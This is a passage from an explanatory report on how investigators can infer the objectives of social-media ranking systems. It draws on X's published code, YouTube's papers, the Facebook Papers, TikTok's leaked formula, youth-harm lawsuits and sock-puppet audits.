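5. A final step trades score against variety among roughly the top 150 posts.

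If post A in the example came from a stranger and post B was an original post from a followed account, the fourth step would cut A's score to 0.1125 and B would come first, even though the ranking weights hadn't changed.

The software then keeps 50 posts and shows 35. The spare 15 allow for posts that fail the visibility checks, which are stricter for authors the viewer doesn't follow. Ads can move posts again, because X places ads only beside material it considers safe for the brand.

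X can store a viewer's scored candidate posts for three minutes and reuse them when the viewer refreshes the feed. An auditor who refreshes every minute and treats each screen as an independent observation will therefore overestimate how much evidence they have.

A term can also be in the code without affecting anyone's feed. The August formula has a term for whether someone pauses on a post, but its weight is zero. Mick found the same in December for bookmarks and for watching a video to the end. The December code also contains a 70 per cent cut, which X calls "negativity", for strangers' posts that attract unusually many reposts per like. The cut is switched off, but someone who searched the repository for "negativity" could easily report it as an active penalty.

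### The reply boost for mutual follows

In July 2026 X began to favour posts from "mutuals", people who follow each other (Hutchinson 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*). The August repository documents a change of this kind from start to finish, so readers can compare the company's explanation with the software.

The code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when the author and the viewer follow each other and the item is an original post. It is easy to read this as a "15x boost" for friends' posts, but the reply weight rises fourfold, from 5 to 20, and the other weights stay the same. The effect on the whole score depends on the predicted chance of a reply:

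new score = old score + 15 × predicted chance of a reply

If both example posts came from mutuals, A's score would rise from 0.15 to 0.30 and B's from 0.13 to 0.43, so B would rank first. A mutual's post gains almost nothing if the model predicts that nobody will reply, which is why JOPR calls the change a bet on conversation.

In Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's head of product, explains that data on mutual follows had been missing, so friends appeared less in people's replies and the reply section felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". His complaint is about the order of replies beneath a post, whereas the documented bonus excludes replies and raises original posts in the feed. X may have made two related changes and explained only one. Either way, Bier's statement is evidence of a motive,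 but nobody could have learned from it that the mechanism rewards predicted replies.

### How quickly the numbers age

By 4 December 2026, Mick reports, the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, while a report was still at −234. "Not interested" had changed four times:

| August | Late September | Mid-October | Early November | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −43.2 | −47.52 | −52.272 | −53.07 | −55.72 |

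The first two steps are increases of exactly 10 per cent. That looks more like engineers trying values and watching the results than working out what the reaction is worth, though the numbers alone can't prove it.

Mick describes the latest change as increasing the penalty for "not interested", which is true compared with the week before. But only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the like weight had risen faster than the penalty since August. Over that period, the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86.4 likes to 78.7, but rose from 2.2 to 2.8 times the weight for copying a link, which stayed at 20. Whether X had become harsher on uninteresting posts since August therefore depends on which reaction is used for comparison.

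The feed can change even if all the weights stay the same. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk announced in October that X was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. A model that distinguishes long reads from quick glances more sharply would give the viewing-time term more influence at the same weight per second.

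### What the releases leave out

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the January code was a "redacted" version that offered a pretence of transparency and could not really be audited. Lazzaroni complained that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the trained model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever the formula contains.

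X included the weights in its August release, which addressed part of this criticism. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people could now run some of the systems, including the ranker, outside the company. But they would also need the model X is currently using, a real person's history and the posts available at that moment to reproduce that person's feed. They would need the training data to trace why the model predicts that a given post will attract replies.

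Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, argues that preferences once visible in the code are now contained in the model. It contends that the model has learned to treat posts that draw many reactions as interesting, and that right-wing and populist accounts draw a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and disinformation. Researchers cannot tell from the code whether this produces a political distortion, so they have to compare real users' feeds.

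Leibniz-HBI also writes that earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican over Democratic posts. For any such finding, an investigator has to check how the software uses the label involved. A label that multiplies the score is part of the formula, but one that only feeds a report on how an update affected some group belongs with the launch criteria and changes the feed only if managers act on the report.

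Some settings are also missing. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to its description, the ranking doesn't count predicted replies on posts with the reply label. Mick traced this rule through the December code, but the final on/off setting was not public. He guesses that it is on, because X looks up the labels of 200 posts each time it builds a feed. This is sensible, but an investigator should report it as a guess.

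There is also no outside proof that X's servers run the published code, as several Slashdot commenters pointed out. Outsiders can partly check this with the downloadable label files, or with audits that compare recorded feeds with what the code predicts. A match would make the repository more credible, but X could still be making unpublished exceptions for particular accounts.

### Rebuilding the 2023 ranker

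Li and Gao used the published code to study how the same posts would have fared if X had combined its predictions differently, which reading the code alone can't show. They worry that a weighted sum lets one reaction stand in for another at a fixed rate, which they call "engagement fungibility". With the 2023 weights, a 27-point rise in predicted likes makes up for a one-point drop in predicted replies, however low predicted replies already are. They class likes and retweets as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones.

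The data come from the months before and just after the 2024 US election, when the 2023-era system was in use. Credibility labels were based on the news sites that posts linked to, and only about 2.2 per cent of posts received one. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of all replies, retweets and quotes on low-credibility posts and 46.4 per cent on high-credibility posts. This difference was observed in the data and doesn't depend on the simulation.

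Li and Gao then trained a small version of the Heavy Ranker to predict four reactions from 18 features. X's file had no weight for quotes, so they chose 2. The simulator turned each post's score into a number of views and drew replies, retweets, likes and quotes at random from those views. They set its free parameters so that the simulated reply counts resembled the real ones, then varied only the scoring rule. They ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts through each rule 100 times.

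The most effective alternative was a gate on the usual score:

S = S_sum × σ((S_slow − θ) / c)

S_sum is the ordinary weighted sum, and S_slow is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes. The function σ turns its input into a number between 0 and 1, θ is the threshold, and c sets how gradually σ rises around that threshold. A post keeps half its score when S_slow equals θ, and very little of it when S_slow is well below θ, no matter how many likes the model predicts.

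The gate moved exposure away from low-credibility posts, but changing the weights seldom did. Of the 2,083 sets of weights Li and Gao tried, 74.3 per cent moved exposure towards those posts. Counting only replies and quotes had 6.9 per cent of the gate's effect. The August 2026 weights made no detectable difference to the balance between the two groups and hardly changed the order of posts.

On X itself, the posts labelled low-credibility received on average about a third as many impressions as the high-credibility ones, although the paper's title suggests that low-credibility posts were winning. Li and Gao describe the gate as narrowing a gap, but it pushed the low-credibility posts, which were already behind, further down. The "advantage" they find is a distortion relative to a baseline they designed, a ranking that requires thoughtful reactions. The gate also didn't pick out falsehoods.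 It demoted posts that a language model had rated as misleading slightly less than it demoted other posts, and a test with X's crowd-sourced fact-checking notes gave a result in the same direction.

The simulation can show what follows from the published formula under stated assumptions. Its total views for the two groups came close to the real figures, which is reassuring, but a different mechanism could have produced the same totals. The rebuilt ranker also predicts reactions from the post, its author and the time of day, whereas X's predicts them for a particular viewer. Its predicted probabilities are much higher than the real rates. The average predicted chance of a like was nearly 0.5 and of a reply about 0.25, while posts in the collection drew under 2 likes and about 0.2 replies per 100 impressions. Replies are therefore about half as common as likes in the predictions but about a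 tenth as common in the data. Since a weight's influence depends on how common the reaction is, the finding that the August weights would barely change the order may not hold for X's real ranker.

Li and Gao acknowledge that a production ranker could behave differently and that their results cover only the immediate effect, before the model retrains or users adapt. X could determine the size of the effect with a field test.

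### What YouTube's papers reveal

YouTube has not published its ranking code, but its engineers have written papers about it. Two of them show how the computed objective changed in the years after the 2012 switch from clicks to viewing time.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes one model that fetched candidate videos and another that ranked them. The first learned to predict which video a person would watch next, with completed videos as the positive examples. The second estimated how long a person would watch a given video if YouTube showed it to them. The engineers rejected ranking by click rate because it often promoted deceptive videos that people didn't finish.

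They built viewing time into the training itself. The ranking model learned to tell clicked from unclicked recommendations, but each click counted in proportion to the seconds watched, and each recommendation without a click counted as one. The odds the model learns are then

odds = total seconds watched / number of recommendations without a click

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for 300 seconds each. The model's odds are the 6,000 seconds watched divided by the 980 showings without a click, or about 6.1. This is close to the true average of 6 seconds per showing, and the odds approximate expected viewing time well as long as clicks are rare. A reader who saw only that the model was a click classifier would wrongly conclude that its objective was clicks rather than viewing time.

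"Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations" (2016) reports that the final ranking was generally a simple function of expected viewing time, and that engineers kept tuning it with live experiments. This is good evidence that viewing time dominated the formula at the time, but the paper gives no figure for how much viewing time YouTube would have given up for something else.

By 2019 the formula was broader. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, by Zhao, Hong, Wei and colleagues, describes a ranker that predicted both engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and what the engineers called satisfaction, such as likes and the ratings people gave to recommendations. The system combined the predictions by weighted multiplication, and engineers tuned the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction.

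If the formula raises each prediction to a power and multiplies the results, high predicted viewing time can't fully make up for a very low predicted rating, whereas in a sum it could. Such a formula would lack the fixed exchange rate that worries Li and Gao. The paper doesn't publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether satisfaction had much influence or only separated nearly tied videos.

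The 2019 system also corrected for position. People click on the top recommendation partly because it is at the top, so a model trained on past clicks can learn to repeat earlier rankings instead of predicting users' tastes. During training, the engineers fed each video's position into a small separate part of the model, and they left position out when ranking videos for users. This shows they were trying to predict what people would choose regardless of where it appeared on the page. Even with this correction, the satisfaction group doesn't measure satisfaction directly, because a like is still a form of engagement.

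## Reading internal documents and launch decisions

Internal documents can provide some of the information that published code lacks, such as which changes a company rejected. The best-known collection is the Facebook Papers, which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US authorities in 2021. They include memos, experiment reports, plans and announcements of changes, often with colleagues arguing in the comments.

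### What to check before relying on a document

| Evidence | What it can establish | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | What its author believed or proposed on a certain date | Treating one employee's view as company policy |
| Dashboard | Which numbers a team watched | Assuming the team tried to raise all of them |
| Experiment report | How a change affected the chosen metrics during the test | Assuming the change shipped, or that the effect lasted |
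| Sworn testimony | What a witness will assert when lying carries a penalty | Applying an answer about one level of objective to another |
| Public statement | What the company wanted outsiders to believe | Treating the stated motive as the only one |

An author's position in the company matters most for memos. In May 2018 a Facebook employee wrote a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the employee thought ranking increased use of Facebook but weakened friendships, and that colleagues disagreed in the comments. The presentation shows that staff debated the question, but not that anyone with power over the feed accepted the argument.

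Readers can also easily mistake a test for a launch decision. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 15-day Facebook test in 2020 that added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to the ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent, but the result alone doesn't show whether Facebook kept the change. Document titles help a little, because Facebook staff marked some "LAUNCH" and others "Planned" or "WIP" (work in progress). But Cameron and colleagues describe one "LAUNCH" document as an internal test, so an investigator should look for a later document or company statement that confirms the release.

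Even a change that shipped may not have worked. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes penalties that halved the scores of posts Facebook's software judged to be bad. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high could still appear at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

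### Inferring an exchange rate from launch decisions

Launch decisions are stronger evidence of a company's objectives than its statements are, because a launch can require the company to give something up. Managers usually have estimates of what a change will gain and lose before they decide whether to launch it. If they approve a change that improves quality but loses visits, they show that they will accept at least that loss for that improvement. Rejecting such a change suggests that they thought the loss was too large.

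Suppose a company cares about two things: sessions (visits to the platform) and views of low-quality posts. Let E be the percentage change in sessions, and Q the percentage reduction in low-quality views. The company approves a change when

E + λ·Q > 0

The exchange rate λ (lambda) is the percentage of sessions the company will give up to reduce low-quality views by 1 per cent. Here are five decisions with invented numbers:

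| Change | E | Q | Decision | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.10 | 2.0 | Approved | λ is at least 0.05 |
| B | −0.12 | 1.5 | Rejected | λ is at most 0.08 |
| C | −0.30 | 3.0 | Rejected | λ is at most 0.10 |
| D | +0.05 | −0.5 | Approved | λ is at most 0.10 |
| E | +0.02 | 1.0 | Approved | Nothing, because both metrics improved |

Changes A and B together put λ between 0.05 and 0.08. The other three don't narrow the range, and almost any company would have approved the last. An investigator therefore learns most from close decisions in which one metric rose and the other fell.

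If the company then rejected a change that reduced sessions by 0.03 per cent and low-quality views by 1 per cent, no single value of λ would fit its decisions. Perhaps managers also considered a third metric, such as revenue, or a different manager made the decision. The calculation should use the estimates managers had at the time, even if later measurements proved them wrong, because managers acted on those estimates.

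The selection of documents can decide the answer. An employee who leaks papers out of frustration with rejected fixes might supply only B and C. These show that λ is at most 0.08, which is compatible with a company that doesn't care about quality at all. A company blog about successful improvements might mention only A, which is compatible with a company that would sacrifice almost anything for quality. An investigator needs both approved and rejected changes from the same period.

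### How Facebook built its 2018 metric

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank the News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

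Judging by these documents, the public explanation was incomplete rather than false. In a training video, an employee gave both reasons, an "ethical duty" to users and the risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them. Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former digital strategist, recalled Facebook executives telling Republican politicians in June 2018 that the changes were meant to counter misinformation, which was yet another explanation. He thought the real aim was to limit conservative material.

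Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points from a December 2017 note, which called them the final weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

An interaction counted as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares also counted if they included a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment between strangers therefore earned 9 points. Hagey and Horwitz report slightly different values for event replies, possibly from another version of the metric.

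The points measured interactions that had already taken place, so they belong primarily with team goals and launch criteria, whereas the scoring formula uses predictions. Merrill and Oremus report that the ranking software also treated a reaction as worth five likes, so the metric and the formula probably used similar numbers, but a document about the metric can't establish every weight in the formula.

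Facebook had just over a month to choose the numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on others resharing their posts. Facebook also studied experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts the people who wrote them would write. So "meaningful" partly meant "likely to get people posting again", which fits the internal worry about declining activity better than it fits the public explanation.

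A platform can also set a high weight to promote a product. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook often did this for features it wanted people to adopt. It gave live videos up to 600 times the weight of other posts, but that doesn't mean it thought they were 600 times as meaningful.

### The changing weight of the angry reaction

| Date | Angry | Love | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | All the new reaction emojis got the same weight |
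| 2018 | 4 | 4 | First reduction |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 | Facebook rejected proposals to treat reactions differently |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Facebook cut all reactions |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | Facebook stopped counting angry reactions |

The weights are measured in likes. Metz found a post from 15 September 2020 in which an employee forecast the last change for about 1 October, while Merrill and Oremus date it to September. A Facebook spokesperson told Merrill and Oremus in 2021 that the weight was still zero, which confirms that the change took effect.

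Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argued that the headline "Five points for anger" misled readers because all five new emojis had the same weight. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had much more influence on which posts rose. Facebook's own counts support this. In 2020 people clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. With the original weights, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from these three reactions.

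But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found angry reactions much more often on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. A post with 20 likes and 40 angry reactions would have earned 220 points, against 100 for a post with 100 likes. The critics are right that Facebook didn't single out anger for a reward, but an equal reward could still favour such posts.

The 2019 rejection is weak evidence that Facebook wanted angry posts. A staff member later wrote that caution had won because managers did not want to distinguish between emotions. In 2020, further research found that people disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts. That July, employees choosing between weights of 0 and 0.5 asked the communications department which was "more externally defendable". Reputation therefore influenced the formula, although no term in it measured reputation.

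After the weight fell to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity didn't change. This result doesn't help much in estimating λ, because the company gave up no activity and so didn't show how much it would be willing to give up.

### Divisive posts, and the fixes Facebook accepted or refused

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so he had an interest in criticising it. But a November 2018 memo by Facebook's own staff reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is only a correlation. Other Facebook researchers came closer to explaining the mechanism. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were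 unusually common among reshares, which the new ranking weighted heavily.

Political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. In an April 2019 report by Facebook researchers, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new algorithm. This is the party's own estimate, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its tone. According to Nieman Lab (2021), an outside report from 2019 found a similar shift towards divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

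Facebook's experiments could easily have missed this kind of effect. In 2018 the company surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between users with the MSI changes and a six-month holdout group. Both groups saw posts from the same publishers and parties. If those publishers and parties had made their posts angrier in response to MSI, both groups would have seen the angrier posts, and the comparison would not have detected the change.

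Hagey and Horwitz report surveys in summer 2018 in which many people felt their feeds had got worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 holdout test in which MSI ranking raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5 per cent. The holdout test is better evidence of what ranking did to individual users, because people's opinions of their feeds could have worsened that summer for many reasons, most of which would also affect a holdout group.

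Employees proposed several fixes. One concerned "downstream MSI", a bonus for the comments and shares that a post was likely to get through a chain of reshares.

| Proposed change | Decision | Reported cost or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count some reactions for less, 2019 | Refused | Reluctance to distinguish emotions |
| Cut downstream MSI for political and health posts, spring 2020 | Adopted | Early tests had reduced false content |
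| Extend that cut to other posts, April 2020 | Refused if MSI fell materially | Expected loss not public |
| Count angry reactions for nothing, September 2020 | Adopted | No change in activity |
| Stop raising political posts for predicted comments and shares, 2021 | Adopted gradually | Facebook judged that the harm outweighed the benefit |

The April 2020 refusal is the most informative. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, briefed Zuckerberg and then wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing the wider cut, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is a launch criterion recorded soon after the briefing, though in her words rather than Zuckerberg's. It shows that a loss of MSI could block a change intended to reduce false and divisive posts. Outsiders cannot calculate λ without the expected size of the loss or a definition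 of "material".

Facebook had accepted the same change for political and health posts, so it apparently weighed the trade-off differently for those subjects. By 2021 it had gone further and begun removing the weight on predicted comments and shares from political posts, so a quotation from April 2020 is poor evidence of what Facebook would accept a year later.

Facebook replied that it had tested several versions of MSI before launch and kept refining the formula. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions". Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and encouraged publishers to make more of them.

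### Short-term engagement against retention

MSI is a useful test of whether Facebook put retention above time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell while the number of people using it daily mostly improved. Facebook kept the change, as a company pursuing retention would. But Metz describes a November 2019 note that credits MSI with increases in daily users, revenue and time spent on the News Feed. Time in the feed could have risen while time elsewhere on Facebook fell, or the two documents may cover different periods. The evidence that Facebook gave up time spent for retention is therefore less clear than the August tests alone suggest.

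The Indian case is clearer. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones there. By the end of September, Facebook was using a "more balanced strategy" that combined MSI with more video in 11 countries. When MSI and daily use conflicted in these markets, the company changed its approach to MSI. Yet in 2020 MSI could still block a fix for harmful content. The simplest explanation is that Facebook used MSI to retain users and, for most subjects, prioritised it over reducing divisive posts.

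The Facebook users described earlier, who went without some quality penalties, fit the same pattern, with more activity after one month and less after two years. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from a 2019 internal document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz, one of the journalists who reported on MSI. They do not give the size of the later loss, so the results support the direction of the trade-off but do not show how much later activity is lost for a given early gain.

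We can roughly estimate how much viewing time YouTube gave up by demoting "trashy" videos, the change described earlier. Suppose the 0.5 per cent loss at three weeks had applied from the start, then shrunk steadily to zero by week twelve before turning into a gain. The total loss would have been 3.75 per cent of one week's viewing, or a little over six hours' worth for the whole site. That is small compared with a lasting gain, so a company interested only in long-run viewing time would have accepted it.

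YouTube made a similar trade-off in 2012 when it added viewing time to its formula. Both accounts come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, and both describe successes. A company has less reason to publicise quality changes that permanently reduced viewing. These cases therefore show that quality and retention can rise together, but we can't infer from them how often that happens.

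### TikTok's leaked scoring formula

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, reproduce a ranking formula from leaked TikTok documents:

S = P(like)·w₁ + P(comment)·w₂ + E[playtime]·w₃ + P(play)·w₄

P is a predicted probability and E[playtime] is the expected time the person will spend playing the video. The formula shows that TikTok counted expected viewing time directly, but not whether viewing time dominated the score, because the values of the weights are missing. On X in August 2026, a like had the same weight as 125 seconds of viewing. Without the equivalent figure for TikTok, nobody can tell whether a video that gets likes would rank above one that people only watch for longer.

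Even the weights would need careful interpretation. Milli and colleagues model a platform that wants to show users the items they value most. If producers don't try to manipulate the ranking, the best weight for a behaviour is proportional to

how well the behaviour separates more valued items from less valued ones / the variance of its prediction

Suppose likes separate the items twice as well as playing time does, but the predictions of likes have four times the variance. Playing time should then get twice the weight of likes. A large weight on playing time could mean that TikTok wanted people to watch for longer, or that playing time was easier to predict. Milli and colleagues note that employees generally choose such weights from A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. The formula doesn't show which explanation is right, but records of those choices would help to distinguish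 them.

### Time-spent goals and the youth-harm trials

Zuckerberg told Congress that increasing the time people spend on their feeds was never Facebook's goal. Cameron and colleagues call this implausible, because the company warns investors that lower engagement could damage its revenue. The warning shows that Facebook had a financial interest in engagement, but not that anyone set a target for time spent.

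A remark by Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed in January 2018, is better evidence against a broad reading of the denial. He told CNN that Facebook was "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform". Time must have counted in ranking decisions if Facebook could overvalue it. The two statements are compatible if Zuckerberg meant company goals and Mosseri meant launch criteria or the formula. A plan that gave a team a target for minutes per user would contradict the denial much more directly.

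US lawsuits over harm to young people seemed likely to produce such evidence, and Zuckerberg attended a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the jury found against Meta and YouTube on 25 March. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. AP (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, and describes the jury as finding that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. That finding concerns design, intent and harm. It doesn't identify which quantity the ranking software maximised, which the jury didn't need to decide.

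Settlements ended the trials that might have added most to the public record:

- Meta settled with 47 states in August for $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. AP's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) notes that the deal came before Zuckerberg's expected testimony.
- TikTok settled with Alabama in September, just before what would have been the first trial against it. Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*, lists terms for teenagers that include a two-hour daily limit and the option of a feed without personalisation.
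- In the second Los Angeles test case, Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, as CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports.

Settlement terms mostly show what the parties could agree on, so a time limit for Alabama's teenagers doesn't prove that TikTok's formula maximised time. One term of the Meta deal is more revealing. Jones (2026) reports in *First US trial against TikTok to test claims* that Meta made $5 billion of its payment conditional on TikTok, Snap and YouTube adopting the same restrictions. This suggests that Meta cared a lot about its rivals facing the same limits, perhaps because it feared losing young users to them. But Meta may also have expected them to refuse, in which case the offer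 would have cost it little.

### What leaks and lawsuits leave out

Several parties filtered the Facebook Papers before the public saw them. Haugen chose what to take, her lawyers gave Congress redacted versions, and news organisations chose what to report. Gizmodo later published some of the files after a review with outside experts. It released three notes from a series on the MSI metric but left out parts one and three because it considered them too sensitive. The missing parts could contain the definitions or test results that an investigator needs.

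Court cases, including the antitrust suits over shopping and search, can force companies to hand over documents that no employee would have leaked. But plaintiffs' lawyers choose the most damaging ones to show in court, and defendants try to keep others sealed. Jones reports that TikTok had settled every case selected for trial against it and had sought to seal or heavily redact court records. Companies have more reason to settle when they expect the evidence to embarrass them, though they may also settle to avoid legal costs or a large award. So the lack of a TikTok document about time goals is weak evidence that TikTok had no such goals.

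Selection can also happen within a document. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) reports that when the states' trial against Meta opened in August, jurors heard that one document called young users "the best ones" and another called teenagers "hooked". Young users could be "the best ones" because they stay for years, advertisers pay more to reach them or they adopt new features first. Each reading would support a different claim about Meta's objectives. Either a manager reporting success or a researcher raising an alarm could have written "hooked". To choose between these readings, an investigator needs the full sentence, the author's job and the replies, and then has to find out whether the team launched anything as a result.

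## Using automated accounts to separate the ranking from its users

A person's feed depends on what creators post, how the platform ranks it and how that person has behaved. If one person's feed is full of politics and another's isn't, the ranking may treat the two people differently, or they may have watched different things. Investigators can separate these explanations with automated accounts (often called sock puppets), which use scripts or AI to imitate users. The investigator decides what each account does, so a difference between feeds can only come from the inputs or from chance. The method needs no code or documents from the platform.

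### Setting up the comparison

An audit of this kind has five steps.

1. Choose one signal to vary, such as an account's stated age or its use of a "not interested" button, and decide in advance what to measure.
2. Create matched accounts with the same history up to the moment when the signal changes.
3. Keep the device, place and time the same. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, describe giving each account its own phone of the same model, faking a location in the right US state, and wiping every phone after each weekly run.
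4. Run identical twins, meaning accounts that receive exactly the same treatment. Their feeds will still differ, because ranking systems include some randomness and platforms keep running A/B tests on their users.
5. Compare the gap between treated and control accounts with the gap between twins.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether watching political videos to the end brings more of them. Six accounts share a history. Three then watch political videos to the end (the treated group) and three skip them (the control group). The auditor counts the political videos among the next 200 in each feed. Here are two possible results, with invented numbers:

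| | Control accounts | Treated accounts | Difference between averages | Average gap between twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady feeds | 38, 41, 47 | 52, 55, 61 | 14 | 6 |
| Noisy feeds | 30, 42, 54 | 44, 56, 68 | 14 | 16 |

The difference between the groups is 14 videos in both cases, but in the noisy feeds identical accounts differ from each other by more than that. A standard way to make the comparison is

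t = difference between averages / (s × √(2/n))

where s is the standard deviation among twins and n is the number of accounts in each group. The steady feeds give t = 3.7 and the noisy ones t = 1.4. With three accounts per group, chance alone takes t beyond 2.8 in either direction less than one time in 20, so only the steady feeds provide good evidence of an effect.

The 1,200 videos aren't independent, because each one an account watches affects what comes next. An auditor who ignored the twins and treated the videos as independent would conclude in both cases that chance would produce such a difference only about one time in 200. Recording more videos from the same six accounts may not help much, but adding accounts does. With 20 accounts per group and the same averages and spread, the noisy feeds would also give t = 3.7.

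### Whether TikTok's "not interested" button works

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to make nearly identical copies of a TikTok account. The original account searched for a topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers copied its For You history to new accounts by replaying the app's messages to TikTok. In a separate check, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original account and far more than accounts with no history.

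Clones of a cooking account then behaved in three different ways:

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no known interests. Kaplan and colleagues pooled two accounts per treatment and treated their videos as independent, which overstates the certainty, but noise is unlikely to explain a fall from 30.5 to 4.75 per cent. When they repeated the experiment five times for each topic, the results were less uniform, with the button working better than skipping in ten of the 15 runs.

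Some of the accounts later went back to watching the topic. The researchers counted a "relapse" if such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than a twin account that kept rejecting them. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in five of 15 after using the button. The button's effect may last longer, or the accounts that had used it may have had fewer videos on the topic left to watch. A relapse isn't necessarily a failure of the controls, since a person who starts watching cooking videos again may want more of them.

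### Drift on polarising topics

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tested whether TikTok steers people towards divisive material. A language model classified every video, and automated accounts watched, liked and bookmarked the ones that matched their assigned interests. Most of the 68 accounts did this for up to an hour a day over 15 days.

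Accounts that started with an interest in both cooking and a polarising topic soon received almost nothing but cooking among the videos that matched their interests. Other accounts started with only the polarising topic, though they also watched any cooking videos that appeared. Each topic had eight such accounts:

| Starting topic | Videos on that topic over 15 days |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
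| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

A ranking that simply promoted whatever divides people would not produce this pattern. Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They argue that popularity alone can't explain the gap, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had similar numbers of uses. But total hashtag use is a poor measure of how many new videos people wanted to watch that month. The flat-earth results also fit badly with a filter against falsehoods. Accounts that started with debunking videos received about eight more of them on average, far fewer than the flat-earth videos that believers' accounts received. TikTok may have had few debunking videos to offer.

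During the 2024 US election campaign, Ibrahim and colleagues had automated accounts watch up to 400 videos favouring one party and then spend six days on the For You page. Over 323 successful runs, Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more material agreeing with their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more material from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats.

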